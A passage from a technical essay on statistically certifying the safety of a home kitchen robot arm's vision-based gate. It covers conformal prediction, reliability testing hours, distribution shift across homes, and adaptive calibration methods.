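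The version with one threshold may be the more interesting result. Like Jahanshahi and Chen's method, it calibrates on the largest score in each example, so its 99.99% guarantee covers the whole prediction at once. Its failure bound is lower than the worst-case model's, and its median volume is 40% smaller. But its spheres become large when the prediction is uncertain, because a large q multiplies a large standard deviation. At the 95th percentile their radius is about 1.15 m, against 0.92 m for the worst-case model, so the arm would sometimes have to move more cautiously than it would with no learned prediction.

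An engineer could avoid this by using whichever of the two spheres is smaller at each moment. The smaller sphere misses only if at least one of the two does, so its miss rate is at most the sum of theirs, or 6 × 10⁻⁶. Thumm and colleagues did not test this combination.

The version in the last row uses the network's own covariance without calibration and assumes normally distributed errors, which puts the radius of a 99.99% sphere at about 4.6 standard deviations. It missed 68 times as often as intended, and its failure bound amounts to one dangerous failure every 62 hours. Calibrating on real errors roughly doubled the radius and cut the bound by a factor of about 17,000.

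Filtering out the inputs that the out-of-distribution monitor flagged removed only two of the 436 failed predictions and left the bound practically unchanged, so the monitor contributed nothing to the figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. If it flagged about 10% of inputs, as its threshold was set to do, flagging the same number at random would have removed about 40 failures. The monitor did well on easier contrasts, with an AUROC of 0.998 for distinguishing the training images from a dataset of tigers and 0.986 for distinguishing real movements from ones with shuffled frames. Thumm and colleagues say that the filter could still be crucial in other settings, which is fair, since all the test recordings came from the same dataset as the training data.

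### What the figure rests on

The recordings show seven people from the Human3.6M dataset. Five supplied the training data. Half of the sixth person's recordings were used for calibration, and the other half for checking the model during development. All the test data came from the seventh person. The bound on P(F) therefore applies only to that person, and new people in new rooms may well be harder to predict. Even for the seventh person, the miss rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ against a target of 10⁻⁴, so the calibration did not carry over perfectly.

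Thumm and colleagues also removed all test data in which someone moved faster than 2 m/s, for every method, because the worst-case model assumes that nobody does. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes the sudden hand movements that a gate needs to handle.

The simulation places people at random within 10 m, which puts someone in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour. If dangerous failures grow in proportion to that time, seven more seconds an hour would push the bound above the 10⁻⁶ limit. Someone who cooks beside the arm and is in its path for half of every hour would raise the bound to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, twelve times the limit.

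This sensitivity is partly due to the simulation's size. At the observed contact rate, without the allowance for chance, the estimate would be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the person could spend 13 minutes an hour in the path. Running more placements would bring the bound closer to that estimate if the contact rate stayed the same.

The confidence bound on P(D | F) accounts for chance in the placements but not for chance in which failures the recordings happened to contain. How dangerous a failure is depends on how far the joint strays from its sphere, and all 265 billion trials reuse the same 436 failed predictions, each about 600 million times in different positions. More placements would not fix this. If the test person had once lunged for a falling object, P(D | F) might be quite different.

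One simplification makes the formula overestimate the risk. The cameras deliver 25 images a second, so the shield uses each prediction for ten checks, and the formula counts a single dangerous moment up to ten times.

Thumm and colleagues state that the bound is necessary but not sufficient for level d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable control architecture, adequate self-testing, protection against faults that disable several parts at once, and measures against software errors. Their system has a single channel, meaning one chain from camera to decision with no backup. By itself, it cannot meet categories such as Category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. Camera freezes and computer crashes would also add to the failure rate. If the failure rate of the whole safety function must stay under 10⁻⁶ and prediction errors already account for 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, only 5 × 10⁻⁸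 is left for all the hardware.

Computing speed is also an open problem. The median calculation took 66 ms on a powerful desktop computer, longer than the 40 ms between images, and the two out-of-distribution scores took more than two thirds of that time. With that delay, the first predicted time step has already passed when the prediction is ready. Thumm and colleagues list real-time guarantees as future work.

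They also ran the system on a real arm, with a single depth camera instead of the two ordinary cameras. In every case, the arm stopped before the person could reach it. They do not say how many cases they tested, and such a demonstration could not confirm a rate of one failure in a million hours anyway.

### How many examples a rare failure needs

The minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration examples gives the promised coverage only on average. A team that collects that many and uses the largest error as its threshold has a 37% chance that its own miss rate is above α. To be 95% confident of staying below α, it needs about 3/α examples.

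The table gives both numbers and the time needed to record the larger number of examples if each is a separate two-second window, like those Thumm and colleagues use.

| Miss rate α | Minimum examples | Examples for 95% confidence | Recording time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | about 300 | 10 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | about 30,000 | 17 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | about 3 million | 1,660 hours |

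A miss rate of 10⁻⁶ per prediction is far too high to give a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. At 900,000 checks an hour, the probability that each check causes a dangerous failure can be at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹². Reaching this through calibration alone, without help from geometry, would take about 900 billion examples. Every practical scheme therefore needs a second factor like P(D | F), and the quality of that factor matters as much as the quality of the model.

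Making fewer decisions also helps. If the kitchen arm's gate decides once before each drawer pull, and the arm makes ten pulls an hour, each decision may be dangerously wrong at most once in ten million times. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million test decisions without an error. At 66 ms each, a computer could replay that many in 23 days, but nobody has 30 million different recordings of drawers with the true position of every finger marked.

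### Video frames that repeat each other

A camera at 25 frames a second produces 90,000 examples an hour, but they are far from independent. In the Thumm study, successive windows share 49 of their 50 poses.

Thumm and colleagues correct for this in their test by replacing the number of windows with an *effective sample size*. They measure the correlation ρ_l between failures l windows apart and calculate

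L = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

They then divide the number of windows by 2L. The factor of 2 is there because splitting the 50-frame-a-second video into odd and even frames gives two sequences at 25 frames a second that show nearly the same movement.

As an invented example, suppose that the 436 failures came from 100,000 windows, and that the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring windows, 0.81 between windows two apart, and so on. The correlations add up to 9, so L is 19, and the 100,000 windows count as about 2,600 independent ones. The observed failure rate is 0.44% either way. At the confidence level that Thumm and colleagues use, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.3% with the effective sample size, compared with 0.54% if all the windows are treated as independent.

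The same problem arises in the calibration, which the correction does not cover. With 29,999 calibration windows, the 99.99% threshold is the third-largest error. If the windows overlap, the three largest errors probably come from the same half second of film, so one movement by one person sets the margin for everybody. Even the minimum of 9,999 windows, without overlap, would require more than five and a half hours of calibration recordings.

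The formula also doesn't account for all the windows showing the same person. It measures how quickly failures stop resembling each other as the film goes on. However long the film is, it can't show how much people differ, because the test has a sample size of one person.

### Showing reliability by running the system

An engineer who skipped the modelling and instead ran the robot and counted dangerous failures would need millions of hours. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). For 95% confidence that r is below 10⁻⁶, this chance must be at most 5% when r is 10⁻⁶, so the robot has to run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives this figure and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. For performance level e, at 10⁻⁷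 per hour, both figures are ten times larger.

Three million hours is 342 years for one robot running continuously, or just over a year for a thousand robots working eight hours a day. A single dangerous failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The trial is also risky if the robot is less safe than its makers hope. At a true rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the thousand robots would have about 300 dangerous failures during the trial.

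During the trial, the robots could stay at their default limits while the gate only logged when it would have opened. That would remove most of the danger, but someone would have to determine from the logs whether a hand was in the way each time. Ladkin and Littlewood say the formula applies only if every failure is detected.

They also set a condition that is even harder to meet, which is that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the record. They insist that a similar distribution is not good enough. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records would normally contain no such inputs, so a customer could have a record of millions of trouble-free hours and still see the software fail regularly in a new setting where that combination occurs now and then.

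In another of their cases, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working as intended when they switched on a GPS jammer. Operating records would not have revealed this dependence if GPS had always worked.

After a software change, the earlier operating record also no longer applies directly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines whether engineers could extrapolate reliability from a history of bug fixes, using six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the programmers removed six bugs. By the paper's extrapolation, that program would reach the reliability required for flight control after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the last of these would take 340,000 years of testing. A maker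 that retrains a robot's vision model after each incident is in a similar position, because the hours on the old model count towards the new one only by extrapolation.

In Butler and Finelli's best-known example, an aircraft system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, and engineers would expect to run 10,000 copies of it for 114 years to observe one failure. They reserve the word "ultrareliability" for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and call the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ moderate, which includes the 10⁻⁶ in question here for level d. Their argument shows that the amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, not that testing a robot's gate to level d is infeasible. Running a thousand robots for a year is expensive but possible, as long as nobody changes the software or the conditions of use.

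Others have been more doubtful about how far testing can go. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the dependability required of software in the most critical roles is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful. He argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

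Standards for conventional software mostly avoid the problem. Ladkin and Littlewood note that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends development methods but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the resulting software is reliable. That approach relies on engineers being able to check a program against a specification, and a network that recognises hands has no such specification. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that mathematical proofs about neural networks become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The evidence that a large vision model is reliable therefore has to be mostly statistical.

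### Estimating the tail without seeing it

Levy and Perl propose a way to bound rare failures with far fewer tests. Their tool makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate the probability of a score high enough to cause an error. It can report a failure rate of one in a million after a few thousand tests, even if none of them produced a failure. On small networks of 300 neurons, where the exact rate can be calculated, the estimates were within 1% of the true values.

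The method depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in the tail, where there are no data. The tool tests whether the scores fit a bell curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that sometimes they don't, for example when someone adds typing errors to a language model's input. But a test on a thousand scores mostly checks the middle of the curve and gives little information about events rarer than one in a thousand.

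The uncalibrated version in the Thumm study also relied on a bell curve, and at a nominal miss rate of one in 10,000 it missed nearly 70 times too often. At one in a million the error could easily be larger, and a test of ordinary size would not detect it.

### Sharing the burden with a second safeguard

The gate needs much less evidence if a separate safeguard also prevents harm. Suppose a safeguard such as a touch-sensitive skin that stops the arm prevents harm in 999 of every 1,000 cases where the gate wrongly opens. The gate could then be allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this rate takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or about two weeks for ten robots running day and night.

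This works only if the two safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli call the same assumption about separately written programs the weak point of fault-tolerant software, and they argue that experiments cannot confirm it at very high reliability. If the skin also fails in 1% of the cases where the gate fails, instead of 0.1%, the combined rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the limit. A thick oven glove could make both fail together if the camera does not recognise it as a hand and its padding delays the skin's response.

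## Why might a gate calibrated elsewhere fail in a home?

Conformal prediction's guarantee covers only moments that are exchangeable with the ones recorded for calibration. A manufacturer typically records for a few weeks in a test kitchen, with staff who know what the robot does. The customer's kitchen has different people in it, and the robot may stay there for years. It may also encounter things missing from the recordings, such as a hand in an oven glove.

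### What a test kitchen leaves out

Many differences between a home and the calibration setting only slow the robot down, because the confidence signal drops and the gate closes. The dangerous differences leave the signal high or affect something it doesn't measure.

Suppose the calibration recordings show only standing adults. When a four-year-old reaches up from below, the camera sees four fingertips on the edge of the counter and no arm, so a model that locates wrists partly from the arms attached to them may find nobody. Someone who has slipped and is lying in front of the cupboards is in full view, but the model may mistake a person in that posture for a heap of laundry, in which case the drawer will open above their head. A wheelchair user's hands are at counter height, and the footplates stick out beyond the padding that a system like Svarny and colleagues' adds around each body point.

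If a cat jumps onto the counter while the arm is wiping at 0.8 m/s, the model correctly detects no hand, and the arm hits the cat. A stricter threshold would not help, because the score only measures errors about hands.

Changes in the room can also make the gate fail. An open fridge door hides anyone behind it. Calibration data recorded in June doesn't include the low December sun, which washes out half the counter. A stool pushed against a cupboard creates a new place to trap a leg, so a map of trapping points like the one SARA shield uses is wrong until someone updates it. New objects can keep the gate closed needlessly or open it when it should stay closed. A chrome kettle reflects the hand pouring from it, which at worst keeps the gate closed, but a high chair clamped to the counter puts a baby's hands where no hand was during calibration.

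Slow change is harder to detect. A toddler who couldn't reach the drawer in March can reach it in September. Grease builds up on the lens, and the arm takes longer to stop as its brakes wear. Because these changes are small from week to week, a detector that compares today with last week misses the growing difference between the kitchen and the calibration data.

### One home counts as one example

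Recording in real homes improves calibration, but the gate can still fail much more often in one home than in the others. Suppose the engineers film the robot in 20 homes and collect 50,000 frames in each. In 19 homes, the gate misses a hand in 0.1% of the moments when it is open. In the last home, where the sink is under a west-facing window, it misses a hand in 20% of them.

None of the 20 homes has a miss rate near the pooled 1.1%, even though a million frames make that figure look extremely precise. A 21st home will probably resemble either the 19 good homes or the one bad one. With one bad home in 20, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 22% of all homes being bad. Testing another 20 homes would narrow that range, but collecting another million frames from the same 20 would not.

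Frames from a new home aren't exchangeable with the million old ones, because frames from the same home resemble each other. The homes themselves are exchangeable if the engineers sampled them from the same population as customers' homes. The rank argument then works with one score per home, such as the margin that would have covered the true wrist position in 99.99% of the moments in one month when the gate was open.

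With one score from each of 20 homes, the smallest miss rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the threshold is the largest margin that any of the 20 homes needed. A new home then has a 95% chance of needing no more than that margin, averaged over calibration sets. For the particular 20 homes they picked, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the margin is wide enough for at least 86% of homes (0.05^(1/20)).

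That leaves up to one home in seven where the miss rate has no bound. If those homes had 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, they alone would bring the average over all homes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, fourteen times the limit for performance level d.

The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of homes, always using the worst home's margin. The last column gives the corresponding results for homes with a young child, assuming that one in five recorded homes has one.

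| Homes recorded | Share of all homes covered, with 95% confidence | Share of homes with a young child covered, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 47% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 99% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Four homes with children say very little about children. For wheelchair users it would be worse, since 20 homes may well include none.

The table also assumes that the homes were drawn at random. If the manufacturer recruited twenty volunteers from its own staff, there could easily be no toddler or frail grandparent in any of their homes, and then even the 86% would be too optimistic. Each score covers one month, so the guarantee applies only to months like the ones filmed.

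### A guarantee that counts rooms

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) used this kind of calibration on a four-legged robot that walks around obstacles. An off-the-shelf neural network draws three-dimensional boxes around the furniture. The boxes are often too small or slightly out of place, so the robot enlarges them by a margin.

They set the margin in an unusual way. For each calibration room, they ran the network from every position in a fixed set that the robot's planner could use. The room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes enclose all the real obstacles from all of those positions. Because the worst position sets the score, the guarantee doesn't depend on which route the robot takes.

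They treat the rooms as independent draws and give 400 as an example of a modest-sized calibration set. They aim to cover 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence that this coverage holds for the particular calibration set they have. By the formula above, that requires at least 29 rooms, so 20 homes would not be enough.

The margin was 73 cm on each side of every box. Calibrating the same network for the same 85%, but averaging its errors over rooms and positions, gave a margin of 2 cm. A real robot then used each margin in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. With the 2 cm margin, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. With the 73 cm margin, it stayed safe in 90% of trials, and its paths were about as long. In simulation, the robot with the 73 cm margin had no collisions in 100 new rooms, though it reached its goal slightly less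 often than the less cautious versions.

This is good evidence for counting by room, and it is encouraging that a margin calibrated entirely in simulation held up with real chairs. It is weaker evidence about homes, because all 30 arrangements were in the same 8 m by 8 m room and every obstacle was a chair. Three unsafe trials in 30 are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%, so the result is consistent with the 85% target but doesn't confirm it.

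The surroundings were also static, and the method depends on that. A 73 cm margin would block most doorways, so as the robot walks, it shrinks the boxes by keeping only the space that every view has marked as occupied. This is valid for a chair, which must lie inside the overlap of all the enlarged boxes. A cat that crosses the room between two views may be outside the overlap, and the robot could then treat both of its positions as free space. *Perceive With Confidence* lists moving agents as future work.

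A kitchen arm has less room. If a hand is resting 40 cm away, a 73 cm margin keeps the gate closed. The arm would need a much better model to benefit from this kind of guarantee, which would still not cover 15% of homes.

### When the average hides a group that always fails

Suppose the manufacturer checks coverage after delivery and finds 86% instead of the promised 90%. Even that small shortfall could be serious, because the extra misses may almost all involve one group, such as hands behind a cupboard door.

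Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how uneven coverage can be in three families of vision-language classifiers (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), which label an image by comparing it with written category names. They calibrated each classifier on 25,000 ordinary photographs, so that its set of possible labels should include the right one 90% of the time. Then they tested it, without recalibrating, on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each of a thousand kinds of object.

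Average coverage was 86% for all three families, but 10% to 12% of object classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 images per class and true coverage of 90%, almost no class would fall that low by chance. In the worst classes, the predicted set of labels never included the correct one.

Average coverage stayed high because of the easy images. When the model's best guess was right, its prediction set contained the correct label 97% to 99% of the time, but when the guess was wrong, the set contained it only 65% to 75% of the time. A class that the model mostly gets wrong therefore has poor coverage, but this barely lowers the average because there are a thousand other classes.

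Sharma and Dutta found that a class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on the photographs were only weakly correlated with its coverage on the drawings (0.06 to 0.19). They tested a limited set of indicators, so a better one may exist. Similarly, a robot's model could do equally well on adults and children in the test kitchen and still fail on children in somebody's home.

Setting a separate threshold for each class also failed after the change. On photographs, it raised the worst class's coverage from about 0.20 to over 0.50. On drawings, the worst class's coverage stayed at zero, because the thresholds that classes needed had little relation to the ones they had needed before. More than half the classes needed a larger threshold.

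Raising the coverage target to 99.9% increased CLIP's prediction sets to an average of 453 labels out of 1,000, but coverage for its worst class still reached only 0.31. In the kitchen, that would be like a region around the wrist that fills nearly half the room and still misses most of the hands in one group. Larger models were more accurate on average, but they left about the same share of classes with coverage below 0.70.

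When the classifier answered only if its set had five labels or fewer, coverage among those answers was 0.88 to 0.90, close to the target. It answered for 47% to 74% of the drawings, depending on the model. This result is more encouraging for gates, since a gate that opens only when the predicted region is small works on the same principle. But the coverage was observed, not guaranteed, and it is again an average. It does not show whether the classifier did well on the hard classes when it answered or declined to answer for those drawings.

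Drawings differ from photographs much more than one kitchen differs from another, and these are classifiers, not robots. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of ordinary photographs, average coverage fell only to between 0.87 and 0.89. Only recordings of the people in real homes can show how much a gate's coverage would vary among them.

### Failure detectors on new tasks and altered scenes

The tests closest to a working gate involve failure detectors for vision-language-action models (VLAs). In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to raise an alarm before a VLA fails. They ran NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 on 218 simulated tasks, held some tasks out, and repeated this with 14 splits. Held-out tasks either combined familiar parts in a new way or required a skill missing from training.

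One version of the detector used an ordinary conformal threshold, calibrated on successful runs and meant to keep false alarms below a chosen target. The table shows its results. A failure counts as caught only if the alarm came by the time the run went wrong.

| Target for false alarms | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
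|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 16% | 53% | 35% |
| 20% | 19% | 37% | 73% | 62% |
| 30% | 29% | 57% | 83% | 77% |

The detector's average false-alarm rate was almost exactly what the theory predicts on familiar tasks, but it nearly doubled on new ones. The detector also caught fewer failures on the new tasks. Because both kinds of error increased, adjusting the threshold cannot undo the effect of the change in task.

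Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration that limits both false alarms and late or missed alarms, and returns no threshold when the data can't support both limits. It returned no threshold in about half the splits. With false alarms limited to 20%, the highest catch rate it could guarantee in at least half of the splits was 35% of failures caught in time. Where it did return a threshold, both guarantees held in every split on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in five of seven splits and the guaranteed catch rate in four. This is better than the ordinary threshold, which met its 20% target on new tasks in only three of 14 splits. However, a detector that may miss 65% of failures or catch them too late is not much use for a gate.

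Familiarity scores did especially badly when the task changed. One compared each moment's features with those of stored successes and failures. It was among the best detectors on familiar tasks, scoring 71 out of 100 for early detection, but scored only 16 when the test required a new skill. An alarm that went off at random would score at most 20.

On a real arm, the probe from Podolinsky and colleagues scored 48 for early detection on familiar tabletop tasks and 26 on a new one. Each split of the real-arm data had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration, which is too few for a false-alarm target below about 7% and far too few for the stricter method to certify anything useful. Calibrating on twenty homes with one score each would be nearly as limiting.

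As in the tests by Gu and colleagues, these were task failures. In simulation the robot most often went for the wrong object, and on the real arm it most often failed to grasp. A missed failure is therefore only a rough stand-in for a missed hazard.

Changing the scene can cause problems even when the type of task stays the same. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started from Gu and colleagues' SAFE detector and tested it on a real arm with clutter, different lighting, new objects, new starting positions and some new tasks. They measured performance with the *F1 score*, averaged over a range of thresholds. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

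| Detector | F1 with π0 | F1 with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, trained and calibrated on the original scenes | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, with altered scenes added to both | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Raising an alarm on every run scores well here because most runs failed (about 58% for π0, calculated from the F1 score), but a gate that did this would never open. If SAFE's alarms on π0 were right at least as often as random ones, its F1 score of 0.41 means that it caught very roughly three failures in ten.

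SAFECAST adds runs with deliberate changes, such as a plush toy next to the target or a reworded instruction, to both the training and the calibration data. This helped with both VLAs, and the improvement on the real arm was statistically significant on a separate measure of how well the scores ranked failures above successes. In simulation, though, a pool with many kinds of visual and language changes generally did worse than one with only extra objects and reworded instructions, so a manufacturer can't count on variety alone to prepare a detector for homes. Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore exchangeability and may still fail on changes unlike the ones they added.

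### Evidence from homes that people live in

None of these robot tests measured a gate in an occupied home. Dixit and colleagues used a room of chairs, while Podolinsky and colleagues and Rajaprakash and colleagues tested arms on set tasks such as putting a marker in a bowl. The tests provide no miss rate for hands, no record of contacts and no injury count from families going about their day, and none ran in one place for months.

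A home trial of realistic size would give only limited evidence that the gate is safe. Twenty robots that each work eight hours a day for a year run for 58,400 hours. If nobody got hurt, the manufacturer could claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour. That bound is fifty times the limit for dangerous failures at level d, and it assumes the same injury rate in every home. If one home in ten has some feature that defeats the gate, a trial in 20 homes has a 12% chance of including no such home.

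Harmless contacts are more common than injuries, so they would provide more information from the same hours. A trial would need to log every touch, with its force and whether the gate was open, and to report the results for each home separately. The average over 20 homes could be low even if the arm bumped into somebody every week in one of them.

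## Can the guarantee be repaired when conditions change?

A customer's kitchen will differ from the homes a manufacturer has recorded, no matter how many it records, and will keep changing after the robot arrives. Statisticians have extended conformal prediction to such non-exchangeable data, but each extension replaces exchangeability with another assumption. Its value for the kitchen arm depends on whether anyone could check that assumption in a home.

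### Reweighting the calibration data

Suppose the engineers recorded ten daytime moments for every evening one. In the customer's home, half of all moments with a hand over the counter come in the evening, when the model makes larger errors. The threshold from the test kitchen is then too small. *Weighted conformal prediction* corrects it by giving each calibration example x a weight:

w(x) = (probability of x in the home) / (probability of x in the calibration data)

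An evening example gets 0.5 ÷ (1/11) = 5.5, and a daytime example gets 0.5 ÷ (10/11) = 0.55. The threshold q is the smallest error for which

(weight of calibration examples with errors up to q) / (weight of all calibration examples + weight of the new moment) ≥ 1 − α

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rank rule, in which each of the 100 errors is equally likely to belong to the new moment. With unequal weights, each error's chance is proportional to its weight. The new moment's weight appears only in the denominator because the error at that moment is unknown and could be the largest.

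With 90 daytime and 9 evening examples, the calibration weights add up to 99. A new evening moment adds 5.5, which is 5.3% of the new total. That exceeds the permitted 5%, so no finite q meets the condition, and the gate stays closed every evening. With ten times as many recordings, q becomes finite, and up to eight of the 90 evening errors may exceed it. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a standard approximation (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the original 99 examples are equivalent to about 33 equally weighted ones.

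The new guarantee is 95% coverage in the home, still averaged over calibration sets and situations. It requires exact weights and that the same image leads to the same distribution of errors in the test kitchen and the home. Weights based on images cannot correct for differences in how people in the same posture behave. For example, test-kitchen staff may hold still when they see the arm coming, while a teenager at home may reach past it for the toaster.

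Engineers can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell home images from calibration images. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an image a probability p of coming from the home, the image's weight is p/(1 − p). Nobody has to mark the true wrist positions for this, so the arm could collect the home images during its first weeks at the default limit.

A good classifier will recognise the family's kitchen tiles and give every home image a p close to 1 and every calibration image a p close to 0, which makes the weights useless. The engineers could remove the tiles from its input, but then they have to be right about which features affect the errors. Weighting also can't make up for cases missing from the calibration data. If those data contain no four-year-olds, the ratio for a four-year-old's hand is infinite.

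### Allowing for every shift up to a stated size

Engineers who can't estimate the weights may still be able to bound them. If no kind of moment is more than Γ times as common in the home as in the calibration data, the miss rate can grow at most Γ-fold, because each kind of miss becomes at most Γ times as common. Calibrating for a miss rate of α/Γ therefore keeps the rate in the home at or below α. In the evening example Γ is 5.5, so the engineers calibrate for a miss rate of 0.91% and need at least 109 examples.

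Engineers could repair the guarantee if they can bound the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. A distance of ε can raise the miss rate by at most ε, so they calibrate for α − ε to keep the rate in deployment at or below the target α. With a 5% target, 99 calibration errors and a bound of 2%, the threshold is the 97th smallest error. If the bound is 5% or more, no finite threshold preserves the guarantee.

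Raising the share of evening moments from one in eleven to one in two is a shift of 41% in total variation distance. Under that measure, the shift keeps the gate closed permanently. Under Γ, it requires a wider margin and a few more recordings. Both calculations are valid, so whether the robot can use its looser limits depends on which measure is used.

Another version limits the change in the score itself. If a knock to the camera can move every predicted wrist by at most 2 cm, a threshold of q + 2 cm still covers the wrist 95% of the time. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, combine this with a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand. To have confidence 1 − δ in it, they calibrate for a stricter miss rate:

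α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This formula, like the one Luo and colleagues used, needs about 600 examples for a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, while the exact calculation needs 59.

These are all forms of *robust conformal prediction*, and they all require someone to choose Γ, ε or the 2 cm. Calibration data from the test kitchen contain no information about how different a home will be. A manufacturer that wants the gate to open has a commercial reason to choose a small number. It could instead measure the shift in real homes, but each home supplies only one measurement, and a sample of 20 homes is again too small to show much about the unusual ones.

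### Moving the threshold after each error

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. The robot keeps a working miss rate α_t and updates it after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

err_t is 1 if the wrist was outside its region and 0 if it was inside, and γ sets the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.95 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so the two balance at one miss for every 19 hits. The table shows what happens to a gate with 99 calibration errors if it misses several times in a row.

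| Misses in a row | α_t | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 95th smallest error |
| 1 | 4.05% | 96th smallest |
| 2 | 3.10% | 97th smallest |
| 3 | 2.15% | 98th smallest |
| 4 | 1.20% | largest error |
| 5 | 0.25% | none, so the region is the whole kitchen |

The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T predictions,

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses)

and rearranging gives

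number of misses = αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ

When α_t is zero or less, the region covers everything and a miss is impossible, so α_t can never fall below −γ. The number of misses in T predictions is therefore at most 0.05T + (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01, or 5% of all predictions plus six. This holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. But the bound limits only the total number of misses, so it allows six in the first ten predictions.

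The guarantee also averages over moments when the gate is closed. Suppose the model consistently places one child's hands half a metre from where they are, a larger error than any of the 99 in the calibration set. After five misses the region covers the whole kitchen and the gate closes. Every prediction then counts as a hit, because the wrist is somewhere in the kitchen. After 15 such hits α_t is back at 1%, the threshold becomes finite again, and the next prediction misses. From then on the system misses exactly once in every 20 predictions, which is every two seconds at ten predictions a second. The 5% guarantee holds, but the prediction is wrong every time the gate could open.

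A larger γ makes the threshold adjust faster after a miss, but the effect of the miss also fades sooner. With γ = 0.05, one miss closes the gate, and three hits make the threshold finite again.

It is better to update α_t only when the gate is open. The same sum then limits the misses among open moments to 5% of those moments plus six. In the example, the gate would close after five misses and stay closed until someone recalibrated it, as a parent would want. However, a chance run of misses would also close the gate until someone recalibrated it.

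Either way, the robot has to check whether each prediction was right. For a visible wrist, it can compare the predicted position with the measured one half a second later, but both come from the same cameras, so a hand they never detect produces no error. The problem is worse for the drawer, because if the arm pulls with 180 N while fingers are behind the drawer front, the robot can detect its mistake only when the drawer pinches them, and it may not detect it even then. An update rule that depends on injuries for feedback is no basis for a force limit. Such a rule is more defensible for a speed limit, provided that a second sensor checks the cameras.

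Engineers can apply the same update to a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action a controller proposes and substitutes a cautious one when the action looks dangerous. Each time the filter wrongly classifies an action as safe, the update raises the predicted margin required for the next action. This method needs the same feedback and gives the same long-run guarantee.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and adaptive margins in simulation. A robot had to cross a crowd of ten people who avoided it and each other. It predicted each person's path for the next five steps, or 1.25 seconds. The allowed miss rate was 5% per step, so the chance that a given person stayed within all five prediction regions should be at least 75%.

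A fixed margin, calibrated on crowds with no robot in them, covered 82% to 85% of the paths. Adaptive margins covered 89% to 96%. The proposed method, in which the robot makes a plan, simulates how people would react to it, calibrates its margin on the simulated reactions and plans again, covered 90% to 93%. Ignoring the robot's effect on people therefore reduced the fixed margin's coverage somewhat, but none of the averages fell below the floor.

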